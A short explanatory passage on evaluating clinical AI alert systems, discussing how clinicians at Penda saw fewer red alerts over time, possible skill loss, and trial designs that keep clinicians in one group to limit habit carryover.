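Even an unaided decision may not be fully independent if the doctor uses the AI for every other patient. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. They seem to have learned to avoid red alerts, perhaps by becoming better clinicians or perhaps by writing notes that didn't trigger them. Other doctors might lose skills they no longer practise. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned each clinician to a single group because they expected habits to carry over between cases. An organisation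 could do something similar by having a few clinicians work without the AI for several weeks at a time, although some habits would probably last longer than that.
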